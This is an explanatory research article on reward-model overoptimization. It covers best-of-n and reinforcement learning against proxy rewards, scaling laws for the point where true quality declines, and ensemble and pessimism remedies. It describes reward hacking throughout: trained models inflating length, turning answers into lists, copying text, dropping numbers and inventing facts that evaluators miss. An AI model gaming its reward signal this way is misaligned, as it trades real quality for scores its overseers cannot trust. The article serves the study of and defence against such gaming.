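# Can better measurement keep up with strong optimization?

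## What does it mean for a measure to keep up with an optimizer?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people aim at it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975, and it appears wherever people reward, select or train by a number, in schools as well as in machine learning. One response is to limit the optimization. Another is to build a better measure, but nobody has settled whether better measures can stay ahead as optimization gets stronger.

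Starting in 1993, Texas rated each high school by the share of tenth-graders who passed exams in reading, writing and mathematics. Local newspapers printed the ratings, and a school with the lowest one, Low-Performing, faced an evaluation that could end in layoffs or closure. The true goal is what the people who set the measure want, whether or not anyone can measure it. In this case, the state wanted students who would do well later in life. The pass rate is the proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true goal. Optimization pressure is how hard something, here a school, pushes for a high proxy score.

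*School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) linked the school records to later records of college and wages. Students whose year group put their school at risk of the lowest rating scored higher in mathematics, were more likely to finish a four-year degree, and earned about 1 percent more at age 25. Where a school was close to earning a higher rating, test scores did not change, and the weakest students ended up with less education and lower earnings. The likely reason is that schools reclassified weak students as special-education cases, which exempted them from the test. A pass rate can rise either because weak students learn enough to pass or because they don't take the exam.

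The point of divergence is the amount of pressure beyond which higher proxy scores come with less of the true goal. The Texas data do not locate that point, because the good and bad results come from schools in different positions and nobody tracked a single school as the pressure on it steadily rose. Researchers can run that test on language models by increasing the pressure gradually and observing the results.

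### Reward models and two ways of pushing on them

A developer who wants helpful answers from a language model has no formula for helpfulness. So the developer shows people pairs of answers, records which answer in each pair they prefer, and trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences. The reward model scores any answer, and that score serves as the proxy for helpfulness.

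The simplest way to optimize against a proxy is best-of-n, which means drawing n answers to the same question and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, which answered questions using a web browser, picking the best of 64 answers beat the version trained by reinforcement learning.

Researchers measure the pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized system's outputs and the starting system's. For each answer from the optimized system, they divide its probability under that system by its probability under the starting system and take the natural logarithm. The average over many answers estimates the KL divergence, in nats. If a system redraws from the starting system until an answer lands in some chosen set, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of that set's probability under the starting system.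 Accepting only the top 1 percent of answers therefore gives a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

Best-of-n is a softer version of the same thing. Rank all possible answers by proxy score and give each a percentile u between 0 and 1. For a single draw, u is uniform. For the best of n draws, u has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which bunches up near 1. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u works out to −1/n. Hence

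KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

A thousand draws give about 6 nats and 60,000 draws about 10. Each further nat costs nearly three times as many samples.

The formula is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. In their counterexample, the model has only two possible outputs, equally likely, so the KL divergence between best-of-n and the model can never exceed log 2, about 0.7 nats, however large n gets. The formula is close to exact when the same answer is unlikely to come up twice among the n draws.

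Reinforcement learning can push much further. The developer scores the model's answers with the reward model, adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, and repeats the step from the adjusted model. Because this can carry the model a long way from where it began, developers usually subtract a penalty, and the quantity to maximize becomes

average proxy score − c × KL,

where a smaller c permits more drift. The exact solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/c) and rescales.

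### The gold-model experiment

Finding the point of divergence takes many measurements of the true goal, and human judgments are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one, and trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. Then they optimized language models from the GPT-3 family, mostly one with 1.2 billion parameters, against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score during optimization.

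One of their test questions was what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 draws, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on gold. Out of 100 draws, it was a sentence about tornadoes, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on gold. Single questions are noisy, and at 30,000 draws the top answer was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55. But averaged over many questions, the gold score rose smoothly, levelled off and fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

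Write d for the square root of the KL divergence and set the starting model's score at zero. These formulas then fit the gold scores:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each method, and that may change with the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails for very small d, because its slope is infinite at the origin.

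Ordinary noise in the proxy is not enough to make the curve turn down. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then each point of proxy gain raises the true score, on average, by a fixed fraction of a point, equal to the variance of the true score divided by the sum of the two variances. With equal variances the fraction is one half. This noise makes the proxy too optimistic, which shows up in α, but the true score keeps rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn, and so most of β, to the proxy meeting outputs unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may give credit for length, and enough optimization pressure then makes answers longer than is useful to anybody.

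Bigger proxies had a smaller β, and the change was smooth enough to predict. The size of the optimized model hardly mattered, since models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. In these runs, a KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warned that other training settings might change this.

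These results are four years old, and the models were small by present standards. The experiments also used a gold model in place of human judgment. Gao and colleagues state that their setup does not capture the gap between what people choose and what they really want, and that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

Still, the hump has appeared well beyond the original setup. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and its relatives IPO and SLiC train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested all three on a summarization task, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score, and found the same rise and fall. Runs with a loose KL budget peaked after a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement-learning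 formula also fit these results. For models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that as n grows, selection increasingly favors candidates whose scores are too optimistic.

A decline in the true score is common but not inevitable. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under fairly general conditions, the true score under best-of-n only rises, only falls, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises as n grows. Rafailov and colleagues' largest model, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline over the range they tested.

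### Where the peak sits

For best-of-n the point of divergence takes one line of calculus. The slope of d(α − βd) is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d = α/2β.

The gold score peaks at α²/4β. At twice the distance of the peak, d = α/β, the system is back at its starting score.

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, round numbers chosen for illustration, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2. That is 4 nats, or the best of about 150 draws. If a better proxy halves β to 0.125, the peak moves to d = 4, or 16 nats, and the gain there doubles to 2. Reaching 16 nats takes about 24 million draws. With the old proxy, the gain at 16 nats has fallen back to zero.

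The figure of 24 million needs some care because it is far beyond the 60,000 draws that Gao and colleagues tested. Beirami and colleagues' condition is also harder to meet at that size. Each single answer must have a probability well below one in 600 trillion, which is possible for long answers but not for one-word answers.

For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). Because β is in the exponent, a modest improvement in the proxy can move the peak very far on paper. But distances are not comparable between the methods, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both before and after the peak. OpenAI said the usual limit for reinforcement learning in its early work, such as summarization, was around 10 nats, and added that "not all nats are equal."

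### Four remedies and a yardstick

An ensemble combines the scores of several proxies, for instance by taking the average or the lowest score. If the proxies make different mistakes, an answer that scores too high on one will not score too high on the rest. In experiments, ensembles have reduced the decline.

Pessimism means scoring an option by a low estimate of its value, so that uncertainty counts against it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-n by estimating how unfamiliar each answer is to the reward model and subtracting that estimate from the score.

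A metric is hidden when the people in charge keep its content, timing or existence secret from whoever they are measuring. Texas did roughly the opposite. It released the questions after every exam and left the content mostly unchanged from 1994 to 1999, so teachers knew what to expect.

Revision means replacing the measure as people discover its flaws. In language-model training, developers usually do this by collecting new human judgments of the current model's answers and training a new reward model on them.

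At best, a remedy keeps up with the optimizer by removing the decline in the true score. On the best-of-n curve, that means β = 0, and the true score then rises for as long as the proxy score does. The steady rise in Khalaf and colleagues' results shows that such a proxy is at least possible.

A remedy may also delay the decline but require more resources as optimization gets stronger. An optimizer that reaches distance d stays short of the peak only while β is below α/(2d), so each time d doubles, someone has to halve β again. The remedy lasts as long as someone has the resources for the next halving, which may be large. For preference data, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the best attainable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

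The remedy may instead delay the decline once, by a fixed amount, and further optimization then uses up the gain. How long the delay lasts depends on the optimizer. Going from 4 to 16 nats of KL divergence takes best-of-n about 160,000 times as many draws, so in practice it may never get that far. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so the same fourfold increase takes only about twice the training.

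Experiments cannot always show whether a decline has disappeared or only moved beyond the range tested. In the worked example, the proxy with β = 0.125 is still improving at 60,000 draws, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, so an experiment that stopped there would find no decline.

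## How far have ensembles and pessimism moved the point of divergence?

Ensembles work because reward models trained on the same preferences tend to agree about ordinary answers and to disagree about strange ones. A developer trains k reward models, scores each answer a with all of them, and combines the scores R₁(a), …, Rₖ(a) by a fixed rule. Three rules are common:

- mean: M(a) = (R₁(a) + … + Rₖ(a)) / k
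- minimum: W(a) = the lowest of R₁(a), …, Rₖ(a)
- mean minus variance: U(a) = M(a) − λV(a)

Here V(a) is the average squared distance of the k scores from their mean, and λ sets how much disagreement costs.

Suppose five reward models all give a sensible answer 1.2, and give a bad answer 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 3.0. The bad answer's mean is 1.4, so the mean rule picks it. The minimum rule scores it 0.9, and the third rule, which subtracts λ times the variance from the mean, scores it about 1.08 with λ = 0.5 and a variance of 0.64. These two rules are forms of pessimism, and both pick the sensible answer. But they also lower the scores of good answers that the models disagree about. And if all five models give the bad answer 3.0, every rule scores it 3.0 and picks it.

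### Five reward models and noisy labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They repeated the gold-model experiment with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as gold, proxies with between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and a 1.4-billion-parameter language model to optimize. Human annotators often disagree with each other about a quarter of the time, so Coste and colleagues also made a second set of labels with 25 percent of the gold model's labels flipped. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on identical data. They differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, which changed the order of the data and the starting values of the layer that outputs the score.

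Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n up to 12,500 draws, or about 8.4 nats, which took around 700 hours of computing on A100 chips. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually declined under the mean rule but not under the minimum or variance rule, and the ensembles finished as much as 75 percent above the average single reward model. With clean labels, the gain was about 30 percent and the gold score did not decline under any ensemble. The lack of decline with clean labels is weaker evidence for ensembles, because even single reward models rarely produced a decline in this range without noise.

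The pessimistic rules moved the point of divergence past 8.4 nats, where the experiment ended, but the data put no upper limit on how far it moved. If an ensemble's gold score follows the best-of-n curve, which peaks at d = α/2β, then a score still rising at 8.4 nats, where d is about 2.9, shows only that β is below α/5.8. For example, an ensemble with β = α/6 would still be improving at 8.4 nats but would peak at 9 nats, or about 22,000 draws.

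Coste and colleagues applied stronger optimization with reinforcement learning, training for 3,000 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard algorithm for this kind of training. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and variance rules reduced the decline but did not remove it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed it with no visible loss in performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, twenty times as large, which held back the gold score considerably.

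In one longer run of 10,000 steps, with noisy labels and the 0.01 penalty, the ensembles stayed near their best gold scores. But with a fixed penalty, the quantity being maximized has its optimum at a finite distance from the starting model, so beyond some point more steps add no pressure. The run is therefore weaker evidence than Coste and colleagues took it to be that performance would hold up however far the optimization went. Lowering the penalty would add pressure, and when they lowered it to zero in the shorter runs, the decline came back.

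The experiment gives good evidence about why pessimism helps. When the language model trained on the mean of five noisy reward models, the variance among the five grew about 2.5 times. With the variance rule, it grew by about 20 percent. The mean rule let the language model move toward answers that only some of the reward models overrated. Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and adding a fifth helped little.

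Some of the sample answers are less reassuring. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the model trained with PPO on a single reward model repeatedly called the airport "a major hub" until it reached the length limit. The model trained with the variance rule wrote a readable paragraph that put the airport about 70 miles east of the city, but it is south of Seattle and much nearer. Coste and colleagues call the ensemble answers strong, and the gold scores support this, but an invented distance may not lower the score if the gold model does not check facts.

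### Human labels and more varied ensembles

A language model gets most of its general knowledge from pretraining on web text, so reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model may share its blind spots. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this by pretraining five T5 models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

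Two of the tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, used human preference labels. The third, news summarization, used a reward for factual consistency with the article.

The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out pairs. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8. But they often chose different summaries under best-of-n. With 64 draws, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose the same summary 26 percent of the time, and two from the same run did so 43 percent of the time. Going from one draw to 64 raised the average score from 0.67 to 2.88 when the reward model that made the selection also did the scoring. The summaries selected from 64 draws averaged only 2.35 when scored by reward models from other pretraining runs, so about a quarter of the apparent gain was the selecting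 model's own error. They averaged 2.63 when scored by reward models from the same run, which revealed less than half of that error.

Training on pairs also leaves the absolute level of a reward model's scores undetermined, which matters for the minimum rule. A pair constrains only the difference between two scores for the same question, so one reward model can add 5 to the score of every answer to some question without predicting preferences any worse. The minimum would then mostly reflect which model had the lowest offset. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

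Their main best-of-n results are win rates on Reddit summaries, with 64 draws and the largest reward models. A win means that a still larger reward model, T5-XXL, scored the selected summary above one from the starting model. With the mean rule, which did best here, ensembles with different pretraining seeds won 90 percent of the time and ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds won 87.3 percent, compared with 85.3 percent for single reward models. With the minimum rule, ensembles with different pretraining seeds won 88.3 percent. Sixty-four draws come to only 3.2 nats, so these results are evidence of better selection under mild pressure but little evidence of where a decline would start.

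For reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps at each of several KL penalties. These are the T5-XXL scores for Reddit summaries, with the mean rule for the ensembles:

| Reward models | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.03 | Penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million, single | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 770 million, different fine-tuning seeds | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| 770 million, different pretraining seeds | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
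| 220 million, single | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| 220 million, different fine-tuning seeds | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| 220 million, different pretraining seeds | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |

With 770-million-parameter reward models, performance was already declining at the lowest penalty for the single models and the fine-tuning ensemble, while the pretraining ensemble was still improving. At 220 million parameters, even the pretraining ensemble had passed its peak. At 3 billion, performance did not decline on this task within the tested range for any of them. Variety from pretraining therefore moved the point of divergence, by an amount that depended on how good the ensemble's members were.

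T5-XXL was trained on the same preference labels as the reward models it was used to evaluate. As a check, Eisenstein and colleagues had PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those labels, compare the answers. Its comparisons also favored ensembles over single reward models, but they showed more decline under reinforcement learning than T5-XXL's evaluations did.

### Five exploits that the ensembles missed

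Eisenstein and colleagues also compared what the trained models wrote with the preference data. They identified five changes that the ensembles failed to prevent, using reward models with 770 million parameters:

- About 8 percent of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists. After training, about 50 percent were, both for the ensemble and for three of its members.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long.
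- They also copied more, and the longest stretch of text they shared with the post doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became much shorter.
- Those summaries also left out numbers, which made them less specific.

The preference data partly explain the changes in the Reddit summaries. People slightly favored longer summaries and more copying, and training greatly amplified these preferences. Lists are harder to explain, since they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. In the news task, a short summary without numbers contains fewer claims that could be wrong, and every reward model scored such summaries highly.

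A disagreement penalty does nothing in these cases because the ensemble members agree. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for inputs near the line between good and bad, but underestimate it for inputs far from the training data, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *Helping or Herding?* leaves open how much shared error an ensemble can tolerate. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) studies this question using the covariance of the evaluators.

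### Why the two verdicts differ

Coste and colleagues concluded that pessimistic ensembles practically eliminate the decline under best-of-n, and prevent it under reinforcement learning when combined with a small penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Seed choice alone cannot explain the difference, because Eisenstein and colleagues used more varied ensembles. Best-of-n does not explain it either, because Coste and colleagues used a much larger n, and the declines that Eisenstein and colleagues report come from reinforcement learning.

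The type of label error probably matters a great deal. Coste and colleagues tested ensembles on randomly flipped labels, the kind of error that ensembles handle best. A random flip is unrelated to an answer's content, so each of the five reward models fits the noise a little differently, and they disagree. Human labels can lean consistently in one direction, for example toward longer answers, and then all five models learn the same bias.

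The reinforcement-learning runs also differed in length. Most of Coste and colleagues' runs lasted 3,000 steps, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000, roughly to convergence at each penalty. Step counts are not directly comparable across the two set-ups, but an unfinished run can look safer than it is, because further training might find a model with a higher proxy score at the same KL divergence.

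Coste and colleagues counted only a fall in the gold score as failure, and the gold model had also produced the training labels. Several of the ensembles in *Helping or Herding?* would have passed that test. Reddit summaries doubled in length under the 770-million-parameter pretraining ensemble at the 0.01 penalty, and the table above shows that T5-XXL gave this run the highest score in its size class. The longer summaries may really have been better, but an evaluator trained on the same labels is poorly placed to judge, because an exploit it shares with the ensemble would raise its score too.

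### Cheaper, more varied and more cautious designs

Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. *WARM* (2024) avoids this by averaging the models' weights into a single model instead of averaging their scores. The models are all fine-tuned from one pretrained model, with different settings and data orders. *WARM* also reports that averaging scores does not improve robustness to label noise. This fits the experiments by Coste and colleagues, in which the mean ensemble declined under noise but still finished ahead of single reward models.

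*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) merges parts of one network. It copies certain layers of a language model into eight "experts", one always active and seven that the network switches between, trains the whole on preferences, and then averages the experts back into an ordinary reward model. Fu and Xue followed the recipe of Coste and colleagues, with 3,000 PPO steps and a KL penalty of 0.01, and used a 13-billion-parameter reward model as gold. On a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, the versions that switched on four or six experts at a time generally scored higher than four-member ensembles under all three rules, and higher than a *WARM* model built from three. The gold scores of these *UMM-RM* versions still fell after the peak, but ended well above those of an ordinary reward model. Giving the always-active expert a 0.75 share of the average produced the highest peak, followed by a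 decline, while a 0.5 share produced the best score at step 3,000.

Their baseline was weak, however. In a separate accuracy test on human judgments of helpfulness, the ordinary reward model picked the preferred answer 44.6 percent of the time, worse than chance. The six-expert version reached 57.6 percent.

If different pretraining seeds help, different model families might help more. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used four language models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, to evaluate solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The reward was the average log-probability of each model answering "Yes" when asked to evaluate the solution. It rose more smoothly than the reward from one evaluator. Accuracy improved at first but fell with extended training while the ensemble's reward kept climbing, so using four families at best delayed the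 decline. One of the four evaluators was the model in training, which may have made the ensemble easier to exploit. Even so, the decline is in a true score that doesn't depend on a gold model, since a GSM8K answer is either right or wrong.

Pessimism can work without measuring disagreement between reward models. *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a small network to predict a reward model's internal activations on typical answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, and its error serves as the penalty. This can catch an answer that every member of an ensemble would overrate, if the answer looks unusual. On GSM8K, best-of-n with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3 percent accuracy and fell to 71.5 percent at 512 draws (5.2 nats). With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6 percent and fell to 81.1 percent.

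The same small network, trained only on math answers, did less well on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Accuracy there fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent with the reward model alone and from 18.5 to 11.0 percent with the penalty added. Selecting by the penalty alone, which favors the most typical answer, gave 22.9 percent at the peak and 22.1 at the end, so adding the reward model's score made selection worse on these tasks. The method may therefore work partly by limiting best-of-n rather than by improving the measure.

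Other recent work provides theory for these rules. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the minimum rule to DPO by taking the lowest of the rewards implied by several trained models. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) runs best-of-n on a lower confidence bound for the reward, and proves that the shortfall from the best choice shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Such a bound covers uncertainty from having too few comparisons, but not systematic bias in the labels, which remains however many labels are collected.

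For the mean rule, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) bounds the loss from optimizing a proxy by the proxy's average distance from the true reward on the starting model's outputs. It also derives how fast averaging reduces that distance. Averaging more reward models reduces the distance only to the extent that their errors cancel. The minimum rule works only if at least one reward model does not overrate the answer.

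### Does a cautious start make later hacking worse?

Developers often train a language model first offline, on a fixed set of preference pairs, and then online, by scoring its new answers with a reward model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) claims that keeping the model close to its starting point during the offline stage makes the online stage less safe, contrary to a common assumption.

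They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by DPO with three conservatism coefficients: 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. A larger coefficient holds the model closer to its starting point, like the constant c in front of the KL penalty. They then trained each version online against the mean score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, and used accuracy on GSM8K as the true score. To measure hacking, they divided each score by its starting value and subtracted the true score from the proxy score. The area under this gap, counting only where it was positive, was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

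The evidence for this nearly fivefold difference is thin. There was only one run at each level, with no error bars, and three unrelated numbers fall into rising order by chance one time in six. The gap was also negative for most of the training, and it reached about minus 3 million in the least conservative run. Dividing by a starting value close to zero can produce a number that extreme. Under Sahoo and colleagues' definition, a negative gap means that the proxy has gained less than the true score, which is the reverse of reward hacking, and their area measure excludes all negative gaps. It also doesn't measure how many problems each model stopped solving, and they do not report how much KL divergence the online training used.

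The proposed mechanism has problems too. Sahoo and colleagues argue that conservative training makes answers less varied, leaving the model more exposed to the reward models' blind spots. But before the online stage, the entropy of the outputs, a standard measure of variety, was between 0.81 and 0.82 at all three levels of conservatism. The proof in the appendix leads to the opposite of the stated proposition, with entropy rising as conservatism increases. The most conservative model's answers were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data.

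The most conservative model also had a different online objective, because the weight of the KL penalty in the online stage is proportional to the offline coefficient. A fair test would use the same online penalty for every model, repeat each run with several seeds, and compare GSM8K accuracy at equal KL divergence.

Even if the result were solid, it would not count against pessimistic scoring, because the online stage used the plain mean of three reward models and never penalized their disagreement. That disagreement was higher for the more conservative models (2.09 against 1.80), and the variance rule that Coste and colleagues tested would have subtracted it from the score.

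## Why do several proxies fail together?

The ensembles in *Helping or Herding?* failed to penalize lists and summaries without numbers because every reward model scored them highly. Combining scores can remove only the mistakes that the models don't share, and a short calculation shows how much error the shared ones leave.

Take J judges, where a judge is any proxy that scores answers, such as a reward model or a language model with instructions to evaluate. Each judge's score is the answer's true quality plus an error. Suppose each judge's errors average zero and have variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the mean error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by J². There are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ², so

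variance of the mean error = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With ρ = 0 this is σ²/J, and with ρ = 1 it is σ², so the extra judges add nothing. In between, the panel does as well as a smaller number of independent judges:

effective number of judges = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

The statistician Leslie Kish published the same formula in 1965 for surveys whose respondents resemble one another. When ρ is positive, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, no matter how many judges there are. Five judges with ρ = 0.4 are equivalent to 5/2.6, or about 1.9, independent judges, and adding more can't raise that number above 2.5.

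### How much more search an ensemble permits

Now suppose someone runs best-of-n on the panel's mean score, with K candidate answers to each question. The overstatement is the amount by which the winner's mean score exceeds its true quality. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab prove that the average overstatement is at most

√(2v log K),

where v is the variance of the mean error. (Their bound also includes a constant for each question, which shifts all its answers equally and so cannot change the winner.) For errors with Gaussian-like tails, the chance that one answer's error exceeds t is at most e^(−t²/2v). The chance that at least one of K answers exceeds t is at most K times as large, and that product drops below 1 only when t passes √(2v log K).

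A single judge has v = σ². A panel has σ² divided by its effective number of judges, so it reaches the same bound when log K is larger by that factor. If one judge tolerates K candidates, the panel tolerates K raised to the effective number of judges. Suppose one judge tolerates 100:

| Panel | Effective judges | Candidates for the same bound | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 100 | 3.6 |
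| Five judges, ρ = 0.4 | 1.9 | about 7,000 | 7.9 |
| Any number of judges, ρ = 0.4 | below 2.5 | below 100,000 | below 10.5 |
| Five judges, ρ = 0.2 | 2.8 | about 360,000 | 11.8 |
| Five independent judges | 5 | 10 billion | 22.0 |

Halving the correlation among five judges delays failure more than adding any number of judges at the old correlation. With the correlation fixed at ρ, an ensemble multiplies the tolerable log K by at most 1/ρ, however many judges it has.

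These numbers hold only if the errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. If a few rare answers have enormous shared errors, search finds them much sooner than the table suggests, and estimating the variance from ordinary answers won't reveal the risk.

The comparison also assumes that σ² and ρ stay the same under optimization. That is reasonable for best-of-n, which always draws from the same model, but reinforcement learning changes the model. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, training on the mean made the reward models disagree more. Attacks that work on several models at once show that a deliberate search can find inputs where errors are much more correlated than usual. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to search that reacts to earlier scores, provided the errors still meet the same assumptions after every step, but they warn that repeated training can break this condition.

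The table also compares upper bounds, and Gaussian errors that are unrelated to quality don't make the true score fall. The table therefore shows how much search produces the same exaggeration, not the point where the proxy and true scores diverge.

Picking the candidate with the highest average score makes the judges' shared mistakes more prominent. Suppose each judge's error has a shared part with variance ρσ² and a part of its own. Averaging the scores shrinks only the parts that aren't shared. With five judges and ρ = 0.4, the shared part makes up 40 percent of each judge's error variance but, on average, 77 percent of the amount by which the winner's average score overstates its quality.

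### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

A developer can see how much the judges disagree, but not how much error they share. If the errors have equal variance σ² and no judge is systematically more generous than another, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. In the five-judge example that is 0.48σ², and the variance of the mean error is 0.52σ². The two always add up to σ², so a developer who knew σ² could subtract the disagreement to find the variance of the mean error. But σ² can't be computed without measuring the true quality, because the errors are defined relative to it.

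Afrin and Shihab's paper, from August 2026, proves a more general version. Adding any amount h to an answer's true quality while subtracting h from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged. For example, five judges might all give an answer one more point when it takes the form of a list. Lists may really be a point better, or all five judges may be overrating them by a point. The scores are identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only the scores can distinguish them, whether it takes the mean or the minimum or penalizes disagreement. Without further assumptions about how the errors arise, agreement among judges is not evidence that they are right.

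Finding a shared error requires an anchor, a measurement of quality that does not come from the panel. People often use a stronger judge as the anchor and subtract its score from each panel member's score to estimate that member's error. Any random error in the anchor then enters every estimate and looks exactly like a shared mistake. In one simulation, the true variance of the panel's mean error was 0.625, but an anchor whose error had variance 1 raised the estimate to 1.626. Two anchors with unrelated errors solve this problem, because the covariance between the two sets of estimates leaves out both anchors' noise. In the simulation, that covariance was 0.623. But if an anchor makes the same mistake as the panel, subtracting its score hides the mistake.

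Suitable pairs of anchors are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared the rankings of two reward models from different families, neither of which was on the panel. The rank correlation was 0.42 on GSM8K math problems but −0.21 on open-ended questions. Developers most need a good anchor for open-ended questions because these have no exact check.

Their audits of real reward models show a modest benefit from ensembles. Four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 judges, measured against a single reward model from a fourth family. Noise in that reference model may have made the estimate too low. With 32 candidates from one of the two language models they tested, using all four reward models instead of one reduced the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80. The quality lost by not picking the best candidate fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62.

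Another audit used GSM8K's exact answers as the true score and tested all 31 possible panels drawn from five reward models. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 test problems, and at least one solution was correct for about 37 percent of the problems. Choosing by the mean score of all five reward models gave a correct solution on 10 percent of the problems. Ensembling improved on the average single reward model by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 5.8. No other way of combining the scores was reliably better than the plain mean.

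Afrin and Shihab also derived a certificate, an upper limit on the panel's error that holds with a chosen probability. It requires two anchors and pairs of answers to the same question. With the 80 pairs they had on GSM8K, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, much larger than the typical variance estimate of 0.017. In all 855 combinations of panel, scoring rule and number of candidates, the limit was the largest value the scale permits, so the certificate was valid but uninformative. Useful precision would take about 100,000 pairs.

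### How correlated language models are

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the paper treated the majority label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise that to at most about 2.6.

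The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of the items, and the best single model on 71.8 percent. On a second set of sentences, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 points, although identifying the best model requires correct labels. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes helped little. Across four datasets, the methods that worked consistently closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy Kohli estimated for independent voters.

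All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1 percent of them. Kohli estimates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent.

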